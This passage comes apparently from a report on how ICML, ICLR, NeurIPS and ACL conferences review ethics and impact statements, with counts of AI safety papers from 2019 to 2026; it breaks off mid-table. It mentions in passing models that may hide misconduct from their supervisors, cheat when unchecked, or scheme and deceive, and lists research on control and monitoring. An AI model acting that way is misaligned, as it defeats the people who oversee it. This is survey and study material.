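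Ethics chairs first screen the flags, since many are mistaken. About 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review, according to the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. Each review now needs only one ethics reviewer. A paper's subject alone does not justify a review, even if the subject is ethics. ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026 lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" among its topics.

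Ethics reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Under this definition, reviewers may not flag a harmful practice if it is already common. They should base each concern on the ACL's code, not on their own country's law. For example, they should not apply the British minimum wage to annotators elsewhere.

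The rules on future uses of research are inconsistent. The reviewing guidelines list a failure to consider harmful applications as an ethical issue, but the ACL Ethics Committee advises organisers that ethics chairs should not review "future uses beyond what authors discuss". Under that advice, an author who doesn't mention misuse has less to defend in ethics review.

The committee's records show how much the results vary. This table leaves out conferences with missing or contradictory entries.

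| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns mix recommendations with decisions. EMNLP 2023, for instance, rejected no papers for ethical reasons in the end. Even with a permanent review process, the ethics chair at EACL, the European chapter's conference, did not meet the program chairs until after authors had their decisions, and wasn't entirely sure what effect the reviews had.

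### What authors write

When the ethics section is optional, most authors leave it out. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, found that 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021 (15.7%) had one. The share rose to 23.3% the next year. Almost all authors write the compulsory limitations section. *What Limits Us?* (2026) reports compliance of 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. The threat of rejection without review probably explains most of the gap, though limitations are also easier to write about than harm to society.

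Benotti and Blackburn read all 90 ethics sections. Authors described benefits in 74% of them, possible harms in 52% and harms to vulnerable groups in 23%. In 20% they described none of these, and mostly stated only that the work had no risks, that they had paid annotators fairly or that a board had approved the study.

Authors whose papers went through ethics review wrote more (46 lines on average against 26) and discussed harms more often (69% against 43%). Those two percentages don't fit the overall figure of 52%. If one of them is wrong, the true gap is between 17 and 35 percentage points. Even a large gap would not prove that ethics review made authors more thoughtful, because reviewers picked out papers with more obvious risks and the committee could make acceptance depend on a fuller discussion.

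Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) found many of the same disclaimers in a larger study, *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, which collected 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023. Authors identified no ethical concern in over a third of the statements. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and environmental damage.

The checklists are less encouraging, perhaps because every author has to complete one. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them from EMNLP 2025, including 1,809 from the main conference. For 53% of the main-conference papers, authors did not report discussing any risks. Across all the questions, about 45% of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" were empty or at most ten words long. In 15.5% of the checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for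 example by saying that they had used no data or code and then that they had documented it.

Jinnath and Zhao treat the 53% as authors dismissing the risks of their work, which is a little harsh, since ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. Word counts are also a poor test of an explanation, because "We used no personal data" may be all an author needs to say. A "yes" can be uninformative too, as some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details.

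Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about language technology. Many of the laypeople feared losing control of AI models, or models becoming autonomous, but researchers rarely raised these worries in their statements. The sample was not representative, since the team recruited online and most respondents were between 20 and 40. The questions also differed. The survey was about the technology as a whole, while researchers wrote about a single paper, so someone who had improved a grammar parser had little reason to mention losing control of AI.

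## ICML's required impact statement and ICLR's ethics statement

In late 2023, more than two years after NeurIPS dropped its separate section on societal impact, ICML's organisers introduced one. The 2023 call for papers had not required it. Authors that year had only a set of guidelines, based on the NeurIPS checklist, which included a question on whether they had discussed harms such as disinformation. Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), the program chairs for 2024, announced in *ICML 2024* that every submission to that year's conference would need an impact statement. They also set up an ethics review committee to bring ICML closer to NeurIPS and ICLR.

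In ICML's 2024 call for papers, the chairs described the impact statement in almost the same words NeurIPS had used in 2020. The rule has hardly changed since. For 2026, ICML required every paper to include the statement as a separate section at the end, which did not count towards the eight-page limit.

### The stock sentence

Authors who see nothing in particular to report may copy a stock two-sentence statement that their work aims to advance machine learning and could affect society in many ways, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

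Authors who copied the NeurIPS stock sentence in 2020 claimed that their work had no foreseeable consequence for society, which an ethics reviewer could show was wrong. ICML authors concede that there are consequences and say only whether they feel these need mentioning, which is much harder to refute.

ICML allows the standard sentence where the expected effects are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". This criterion depends on how new a harm is, but severity would be a more useful test. People have used generated text for fraud for years, so that harm is well established, and a paper that presents a better text generator can therefore omit it.

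There is still a good case for the sentence. Someone who tightens a bound on how fast an algorithm converges has nothing useful to tell readers about society, and a paragraph of guesswork would waste everyone's time. The fixed wording also means that a text search would find most of the authors who opted out at ICML, whereas Ashurst and colleagues had to read hundreds of short statements from 2020 to find out who had done so.

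The stock sentence also puts the authors' judgement on record. ICML warns that the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". If a paper on a face generator uses the stock sentence and a reviewer flags it, its authors can't easily claim that they were never asked about its impact. But this is a weak threat. NeurIPS reviewers have flagged roughly 3% to 5% of papers, and if ICML's rate is similar, about 19 in 20 papers are never flagged. When a paper is flagged, its authors will usually just have to write the paragraph they skipped.

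The main objection is that authors can comply without thinking, since the sentence is the same whether or not they discussed their paper's impact. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote Nanayakkara's study of the 2020 statements, found the sentence "slightly amusing" because it sounded like what authors would think without any requirement (*A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, 2024).

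Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the stock sentence. The share is probably well above the 10% of accepted papers whose authors opted out at NeurIPS in 2020, because ICML's condition is looser. Many EMNLP authors also reported no discussion of risks in the checklists that Jinnath and Zhao analysed, which again suggests a high figure. The papers would be easy to count. ICML promised to publish the original submission of each paper it accepted in 2026, along with the final version and the reviews, so a researcher could also see how often authors replaced the stock sentence after somebody objected.

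Abolishing ICML's official stock sentence might not achieve much. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 12,577 statements in which ICLR authors disclosed their use of AI tools, and found identical statements in unrelated papers even though authors write them in free text. ICML authors would probably share unofficial stock sentences too, which would be harder to spot than the official one.

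#### Two proposals for better statements

Hullman would move the discussion into the related-work section and have authors cite published criticism of similar technology. Most machine-learning researchers have little training in social questions but are well trained in finding and summarising papers. They expect trouble if they miss an important citation, but don't know how reviewers judge an impact statement. Authors also tend to write the related-work section early, when they might still change their work.

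A commenter on Hullman's post objected that authors would cite any critical paper they could find at the deadline, and that the same few citations would then circulate for years, however poor or outdated. That seems likely for many papers, but a reader can look up a bad citation and see that it is bad, while the stock sentence offers nothing to check. The commenter also proposed a trial in which a random half of NeurIPS authors would omit the statement, and researchers would compare the effects of the two groups' papers a year later. Random assignment is a good idea, but a year is short and a paper's effects on society are very hard to measure. Comparing which projects the two groups chose next would be easier. Hullman replied that she doubted the statements were useful, and only wanted a better version if conferences were going to require them anyway.

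*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field wrote too few ethics statements and that the ones they wrote often avoided the ethical questions. It recommends that conferences publish good examples and collect the statement with the abstract, before the full paper is due. The examples would help, but the earlier deadline probably wouldn't, since ICML's abstracts for 2026 were due only five days before the papers.

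### What reviewers can flag, and who can reject

The review form has a question on whether authors have adequately discussed their work's negative effects. ICML, like NeurIPS, tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about these effects. Reviewers can separately flag a paper for ethics review. ICML's *Research Ethics* sets out six categories with examples of what authors should do.

| Category | Example of what ICML expects |
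|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | A paper on hiring algorithms acknowledges the risk of bias and, if feasible, analyses it |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | A paper on weapons discusses the risks thoughtfully |
| Responsible research practice | Authors who studied people show that they followed their institution's approval procedure |
| Privacy and security | Authors make reasonable efforts to prevent readers from identifying individuals |
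| Legal compliance | Authors show, where appropriate, that they followed local law |
| Research integrity | None; plagiarism, fraud and similar cases go straight to the program chairs |

The form also has a box for "other". A reviewer worried about accidents, dangerous capabilities or loss of control would have to use that box or the one for "inappropriate applications". ICML's only example for "privacy and security" concerns personal data, though the label sounds closer to these concerns. The 2026 NeurIPS form, by contrast, has a box for "safety and security".

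The legal category is unusually specific. Since 2025, ICML's *Publication Ethics* and its successor have listed eight kinds of system that the European Union's AI Act bans, including systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, predict crime from personality traits, or infer emotions in workplaces and schools. ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the Act where it applies, but does not separately ban research into these systems. The list gives reviewers firm grounds for flagging a camera system that detects bored pupils, for example. It is less helpful for judging a method with many uses, because all eight entries describe particular practices.

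At ICML, the area chair first decides whether to dismiss a flag, settle the issue with the reviewers and authors, or ask for an ethics review. In an ethics review, two ethics reviewers comment, and the area chair makes sure the authors carry out any reasonable remedy. If the ethics reviewers think the problem is beyond repair, an ethics chair gives a third opinion.

This sorting probably saves volunteers from many false alarms. It also means a machine-learning expert, rather than an ethics expert, decides which concerns are too remote to pursue.

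As at NeurIPS, only the program chairs can reject a paper purely on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. But technical reviewers can seriously hurt a paper's chances through their scores. ICML reserves its two highest overall scores for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations" and, like NeurIPS, lists such considerations among the possible reasons for the lowest score. A reviewer who gives a 1 out of 6 for that reason may well ensure the paper's rejection before any ethics reviewer has seen it.

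### The exemption for speculative risks

ICML's *Publication Ethics* for 2024 told authors to discuss their decisions and possible safeguards "whenever there are risks associated with" their methods, applications or data. In 2025 the organisers narrowed this to risks "directly associated" with the work. They added that some risks, especially from general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", may be outside a paper's reasonable scope and "need not be addressed comprehensively". The 2026 policy has the same wording.

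This exemption is partial. It still covers a foreseeable use of a general method, and "need not be addressed comprehensively" leaves room for a sentence or two. Combined with the stock sentence, though, it excuses a great deal. Authors can leave out familiar harms because they are well established, and need not say much about unfamiliar ones because they are speculative. This leaves harms that are specific to the paper, easy to foresee and not yet common knowledge.

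#### A training method that improves every language model

If a team finds a way to train any language model to a higher level of ability at the same cost, developers will use it to build stronger models. Those models will write better fraudulent emails, find more software flaws for attackers to exploit, and perhaps become better at hiding misconduct from the people who supervise them.

In its impact statement, the team can describe fraud as a well-established risk and the other two risks as speculative, because those two depend on what somebody else trains and how. The method only changes the training procedure, so hardly any harm is directly associated with it.

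The team can't rely on the stock sentence alone, because ICML requires authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to address this in the impact statement. The team tested its method on text from the web, so it adds a line about copyright. ICML's rules are therefore stricter about the copyright status of the training text than about the risk that a model helps criminals break into computers.

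A reviewer might still flag the paper, but ICML tells area chairs they can dismiss the flag if the contribution "could equally apply to many other applications". Theoretical papers were the organisers' example, but a method that improves all language models also fits that description.

A method's generality is the reason for the leniency, but it also increases the harm the method can do. Hypothetically, if a voice copier doubles a kind of fraud that costs $10 million a year, it adds $10 million in damage. If the training method increases each kind of harm people do with language models by 1%, and those harms cost $10 billion a year in total, it adds $100 million. Yet because each kind grows by only 1%, none looks like a direct consequence of the paper.

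The authors should probably mention the harm, but it is not a reason to reject the paper, because the method's benefits would spread just as widely and may well be larger. The exemption matters particularly for AI safety because many of the gravest risks, such as losing control of a system, become serious only when models are very capable. Models become that capable through many general improvements, and the researchers behind each one can truthfully say that the danger is not specific to their work.

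The organisers probably added the exemption because authors can't predict every use of a method. Without a limit, reviewers could demand a discussion of almost anything, and authors would respond with guesswork. Other changes from 2025 also reduced what authors had to provide. The organisers began to ask for an analysis of bias only where it was feasible, and made it optional for papers on weapons to recommend safeguards.

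That is a sensible reason not to demand forecasts, but the team in the example already knows roughly how much more capable its models are, because that is the main result of the paper. ICML could ask authors whether their method raises general capabilities, and by how much on tasks with obvious potential for misuse. Other people could then work out the possible consequences.

### ICLR's broad code and optional statement

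ICLR has a more demanding code than ICML but requires less writing. ICLR's Code of Ethics applies to all conference participants, including sponsors. It defines harm as "negative consequences". Researchers must reduce accidental harm they caused as far as possible, and must have an ethical justification for any harm a system is designed to cause. They should also carefully analyse the "emergent properties of systems", which are behaviours that arise from a whole system without being designed, and report signs of risk that might lead to harm.

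ICLR's code contains no exemption for speculative risks, so the team with the training method would find it harder to argue that its largest risks were somebody else's concern. However, ICLR describes the code as guiding principles, not prescriptive rules. It also planned to review the code every year at first, but the current text lists the last review as August 2020.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to read its code of ethics and acknowledge it when they submit. It recommends, but does not require, an ethics statement from authors whose work raises questions under the code. The statement can be up to one page long and doesn't count toward the page limit. Suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". ICLR does require a statement on the use of AI tools in preparing the paper.

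#### How flags work at ICLR

ICLR reviewers complete a two-question form on whether a paper may violate the code and, if so, why. If a reviewer flags a paper, the area chair works with the program chairs and an ethics board to resolve the case. ICML reviewers need only an ethical concern to flag a paper, while ICLR reviewers must suspect a violation. ICLR's requirement probably discourages flags about general capabilities, because making a model more capable doesn't obviously violate the code.

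In 2023, ICLR reviewers flagged 190 papers for ethical concerns. According to ICLR, the five program chairs reviewed all of them, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. ICLR accepted five papers conditionally, the first time it had tried this. It either accepted the others after their authors clarified matters or rejected them on technical grounds, and it reported no rejections for ethical reasons alone. The organisers also discussed papers with ethical problems that reviewers had failed to flag.

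The program chairs' rule for sorting the 190 papers would have kept the training method away from the ethics committee. They sent papers on language models and other models with possible ethical biases to the committee only if there was a deployed system or an immediate harm, and handled the others themselves. Most research comes before deployment, when advice would be most useful.

The violations ICLR has publicised since then have mostly concerned cheating. In 2024, ICLR reported plagiarism, duplicate submissions and collusion between reviewers and authors. In 2026, it focused on undisclosed use of language models and references to nonexistent publications. Software checked the reference lists, at least three people examined each suspicious paper, and the program chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. In their account of that year, the organisers give no figure for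 papers flagged over harm to society.

That doesn't prove that ICLR neglected such harm. A conference can enforce a rule against fake references across thousands of submissions because it can check whether each one exists. It has no comparable test for whether a model will hurt someone.

Anyone with an account can comment publicly on an ICLR submission during the discussion period, so an outsider who notices a danger can raise it before the decision. ICML lacks this safeguard because it keeps submissions confidential during review.

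### What authors give each conference

ICML requires some text from everyone, so authors who might otherwise have forgotten about societal impact at least have to find the stock sentence and decide that it applies. ICLR requires everyone to submit an acknowledgement, but the statement is optional. Authors who choose to write one probably have more to say, but there may not be many of them, since most ACL authors left out the ethics section when it was optional. When an ICLR paper has no statement, readers can't tell whether its authors considered ethical issues and found none or never considered them.

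The team with the training method could satisfy ICML with the stock sentence and a line about copyright, and ICLR by acknowledging its code of ethics and disclosing how the team used AI tools. Neither conference would require the team to report whether its method made models better at fraud or at breaking into computers, although it could have tested for both before submitting the paper.

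## The share of accepted papers that study AI safety, 2019 to 2026

The conferences' rules on harm cover all papers, not only those that study the risks of AI. For years there were no good figures on how many papers do study those risks. In 2026 a group that could find none for the main conferences made its own count.

The compilers collected all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

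- AI safety, which covers the most advanced systems and misaligned behaviour
- truthfulness, reliability and explanation
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The first class is close to AI safety research as defined at the start, because it leaves out fairness and most work on factual mistakes. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in this class.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
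|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Leaving out NeurIPS probably has little effect on the 2026 share, because the three conferences have had similar shares, but it makes the number of safety papers too low. If NeurIPS accepted as many papers in 2026 as in 2025, and 8.3% of them were about safety, the year's total would be about 1,440 safety papers.

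### Growth in number and growth in share

The number of safety papers grew about 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, while their share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold. The number grew faster because the conferences accepted 4.44 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS. The share is the better measure of attention, because a subject whose share stayed the same would still have had more than four times as many papers.

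The 25-fold figure is based on only nine papers from 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the true growth was about half as large. Starting from 2020 instead of 2019 also halves the figure, to about 12-fold.

The share rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026. This rise is better supported than the earlier changes because it reflects hundreds of papers. The share nearly tripled in 2024 and has since risen by about two percentage points a year. The timing is consistent with a response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers who changed subject because of it would have had little to submit in early 2023, and 2024 was the first year in which all three conferences had deadlines well after the release.

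### What the papers study

The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Four topics (interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming) cover 73% of the safety papers.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
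| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and similar protections | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether models could do serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
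| Monitoring | Watching systems for bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead their developers or users | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
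| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to respond | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models made to misbehave so that people can study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biological risk | Help with making or releasing pathogens | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 | 0.1% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and scheming started with almost no papers. The hypothetical study of whether models cheat when nobody is checking would probably fall under scheming and deception, which has 34 papers in eight years.

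The popular topics suit a machine-learning conference because they produce measurable results. Someone who attacks a chatbot can report a success rate, and someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can compare it with earlier models. Researchers can also do much of this work on models that anyone can download. A proposal for inspecting AI companies does not produce such measurements, and its author may prefer a law journal or a policy institute. That would explain some of the shortage of governance papers even if reviewers are not hostile to them.

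The counts for the smallest topics are probably too low, because each paper could have only one topic. A paper testing whether a chatbot helps people make a virus is about biological risk, but the model could equally have classified it under dangerous-capability evaluations. Similarly, a paper on a model organism that hides its goals could count as deception. Even combined, evaluations, monitoring, deception, control, model organisms and biological risk account for only 159 papers, or 6.8% of the total.

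The share also depends on whether interpretability papers are counted. Some researchers study the inside of a model to detect deception. Others study how it does arithmetic, and their results may or may not help with safety later. Without any interpretability papers, the share over all eight years would fall from 4.2% to 3.0%.

### Who writes them

The compilers then searched the text of the safety papers for links to any of the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list. In 2019 they found a link in five of the nine papers. In 2026 they found a link in 150 of the 954 papers (16%) whose text they could retrieve. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one rose from four to 804.

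Some of those 804 papers will have had a link that the search missed, because it covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgments, and the list of organisations might not include new ones. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. If we correct for that and assume that all 45 papers they couldn't retrieve also had a link, the 2026 share is still only about 21%.

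Among the organisations on the list, the large AI companies appear most often. Across all years, Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, in 120 papers, and the next most thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

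Most safety papers at these conferences now come from people with no visible tie to the organisations that specialise in the subject. Safety may have become an ordinary topic in machine learning, which a doctoral student can choose as she might choose computer vision. Many of the newer authors may not be particularly worried about AI. A student who breaks a chatbot's safeguards may just want a publishable result. The developer can repair the weakness either way, but a student looking for quick results has less reason to take on the neglected topics. The compilers concluded that funders should now try to improve the quality and relevance of this research instead of only adding papers and people.

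### How far the classifier could be wrong

The compilers published the model's reasoning for every paper, but their account gives no measured error rate. We can still work out how much its errors could matter. The model can miss safety papers, and it can wrongly accept papers about something else. Its sensitivity is the share of real safety papers that it finds. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other papers that it wrongly accepts. Then

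observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

In 2019 the model classified nine of 2,701 accepted papers as AI safety research, a share of 0.33%. Even if all nine were mistakes, its false-positive rate that year would be only 0.33%. The rate was probably lower, since five of the nine had a link to a safety organisation or funder.

Suppose that the rate was still 0.33% in 2026 and that the model found every safety paper. If *t* is the true share,

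8.34% = *t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.33%

and *t* is 8.0%. About 37 of the 999 papers would be mistakes, which is hardly worth worrying about. If the model found only 80% of the safety papers, the true share would be 10.0%, so on these assumptions the published figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

The classifier's error rate on papers from 2019 may be much lower than its rate on papers from 2026, because newer papers are probably harder to sort. Most papers in 2019 were clearly on one side of the line, such as a paper on faster image recognition, which is plainly not safety research. Many papers now are about language models and use the vocabulary of safety for ordinary work. Training a model on people's preferences can make it more honest or just more pleasant to talk to, and the word "alignment" may appear in the abstract either way.

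The next table gives the true share for 2026 under different assumptions.

| False-positive rate in 2026 | If the model found every safety paper | If it found 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| 0.33% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even a 2% false-positive rate would mean that nearly a quarter of the 999 papers were not about safety, because there are so many papers on other topics that the model could misclassify.

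The true share has almost certainly grown since 2019, but the size of the growth is much less certain than "25-fold" suggests. If the share had not grown, the false-positive rate in 2026 would have to be about 8%, or 24 times the highest it could have been in 2019, which is very implausible. That 2019 maximum also doesn't account for safety papers the model missed that year, when authors used different terms.

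False-positive rates can differ widely between sets of papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested keyword lists for safety and ethics on 225 papers, a third on each topic and a third on neither. They reported false-positive rates of 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. But when they ran both lists over 15,407 NeurIPS papers, only 13% matched any keyword, so the false-positive rate there can't have been much above 13%.

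Checking a sample of the 2026 papers by hand would help correct the model's mistakes. If someone read a random 200 of the 999 papers that the model classed as safety and judged 150 to be about safety, the estimated share would fall to about 6.3%, give or take half a point. They would also have to read some of the papers that the model put in other classes, to find any safety papers it missed.

### Other counts

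Other researchers have studied similar questions using different collections of papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a keyword count of "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, two of which, AIES and FAccT, specialise in ethics and fairness. Roytburg and Miller looked for papers on safety or ethics at 12 venues, including the ACL conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers research in English wherever it appeared, according to its *Documentation*.

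| Count | Where and when | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 count | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Safety of advanced systems, misalignment | 2,328 of 55,794 papers (4.2%) |
| Stanford HAI | Those three, AAAI, AIES and FAccT, 2019–2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | 1,521 papers in 2025; about 8% at each of the four general conferences |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 venues, 2020–2025 | Safety or ethics as the main subject | 6,442 of 102,329 papers (6.3%) |
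| ETO | All AI research in English, 2019–2024 | Robustness, explanation, bias, alignment, testing and more | About 56,000 articles, a little under 3% |

#### Responsible AI at a steady 8%

Two of these counts coincidentally give about 8% for the main conferences. Stanford HAI's figure is for 2025 and includes fairness and privacy, while the 8.3% figure is for 2026 and covers only safety.

Stanford HAI reports that the share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences stayed flat from 2019 to 2025, while the share of safety papers rose about 18-fold. Both can be true because fairness, privacy and explanation were already established subjects in 2019. The responsible AI share therefore started much higher, and growth in safety could have made up for slower growth in the other subjects.

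The totals also depend on how safety is defined. Stanford HAI counted 162 papers under "security and safety" in 2019 and 641 in 2025. In the 2026 count, the number rose from nine to 744 over the same years. Stanford HAI's keywords probably matched a lot of older security work, such as research on fooling image classifiers, which the language model mostly put in other categories. By 2025, though, the keywords matched fewer papers at six conferences than the language model classified as safety at three. Interpretability papers may account for much of that difference, because Stanford HAI has a separate heading for transparency and explainability.

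Some of Stanford HAI's other figures change suspiciously fast. AAAI's share fell from about 13% to 8% in one year. The number of papers with American authors halved, from 788 to 394, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. Chinese research on the subject may well be growing quickly, but American researchers are unlikely to have halved theirs within a year. A change in the data on authors' countries seems a more likely cause.

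#### Safety and ethics together

Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each matching paper was mainly about safety or ethics. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, this left 2,046 of 33,985 papers, or 6.0%. They did not publish the split between safety and ethics for each conference, but across all 12 venues, 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics and the rest were mixed. The safety share at the three conferences was therefore probably around 3% or 4%. The 2026 count gives 3.2% for the same years, although Roytburg and Miller had no data for ICML and NeurIPS in 2025.

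The match is reassuring, but the researchers used only keywords to decide whether a paper was purely about safety. "Explainability" was on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so an author's choice between these near-synonyms could move a paper from one field to the other.

Roytburg and Miller's check on the language model was better. Two people judged 120 of its decisions, and each agreed with it on more than 90%. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but this seems to be the plain rate of agreement, since 111 of 120 is exactly 92.5%.

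They found another 2,156 papers at the ACL conferences, slightly more than at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined. Counting only those three machine-learning conferences therefore leaves out a large body of work on language models.

Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They report that 83.1% of links between co-authors stay within one field, which they see as evidence of a deep divide. That percentage seems to exclude links to "mixed" authors, who work in both fields, because the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give 83.1% only if those links aren't counted. The divide between specialists may be real, but 51% of authors with at least two papers are mixed and so fall on neither side of it.

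In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. These totals are a poor measure of either field's size because the two sets were collected differently. The ethics papers came from the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from an earlier review and added papers from 35 laboratories and other groups, and from individual researchers. This method includes preprints that a conference count misses, but it can't give safety's share of accepted papers because there is no total to divide by.

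#### The Observatory's much larger total

ETO has found far more safety research than anyone else. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Safety articles made up about 2% of all AI research in both periods. Their number roughly quadrupled within each period, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly.

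The latest figures cover 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total according to ETO, so there were about 56,000 in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety would then make up about 2.8% of AI research. The rise from 2% may be partly real, but ETO also changed its underlying data between the two estimates, and all of these numbers are rounded.

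ETO's total is about as large as the number of papers on all subjects that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted in eight years. Some of the difference comes from coverage, since ETO includes journals, smaller conferences and preprints worldwide. The rest comes from ETO's deliberately broad definition, which counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few bad side effects, once they are in use. This includes work on credit-scoring programs that treat applicants fairly and self-driving cars that can see in fog, but mostly excludes work on public policy and privacy.

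ETO's figures are useful for finding out whether engineers are making AI more dependable, but they are a poor guide to research on losing control of advanced systems. In the list of companies with the most safety articles, Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, is eighth with 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

ETO tested its classifier on articles that its staff had labelled. The classifier was right about 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research, and it found 79.8% of the safety articles. When two people independently labelled the same 256 articles, they agreed on only 75%. They disagreed about what counts as safety research, which better software would not resolve.

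Under a much stricter definition, a paper would count only if nobody would have written it without being worried about very powerful AI. This would exclude most robustness research, since companies want reliable products anyway, and much interpretability research. Nobody has applied this test to all 55,794 papers, and applying it from abstracts would be hard because authors rarely explain there why they chose their subject.

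### Papers that never appear in the counts

A count of accepted papers doesn't show how many safety papers the conferences rejected. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, which was 8.3% of all the papers they accepted. They accepted about 27% of all submissions, so if they accepted safety papers at the same rate, they received about 3,700 of them. If the rate for safety papers was 20%, they received about 5,000, and if it was 35%, about 2,850. The 8.3% share could therefore occur whether reviewers dislike or favour the subject.

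Most of the 25-fold rise in the share must have come from authors submitting more safety papers, unless reviewers in 2019 were rejecting nearly all of them. If reviewers accepted a quarter of safety papers in 2019, roughly the usual rate, then accepting all of them in 2026 would have raised the share only about fourfold.

The counts also leave out papers that were never submitted to the conferences. A lot of safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and the compilers of the 2026 count regard this as an important limit on their figures. There may be only nine papers on control because few people work on it, because those people publish elsewhere, or because reviewers reject their submissions. Finding out which explanation is right would require looking at the rejected papers as well. ICLR leaves most of them online, but NeurIPS does not.

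## How safety papers get accepted

Authors can submit an AI safety paper to a conference's main track, a track for evaluations or position papers, AAAI's special track on alignment, or a workshop. The choice affects who reads the paper and what they expect of it.

### Topic lists and what they change

The latest calls from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI (2026) treat safety quite differently.

| Conference | Closest heading to safety | Other subjects under it |
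|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Socio-technical aspects of AI | Not specified |
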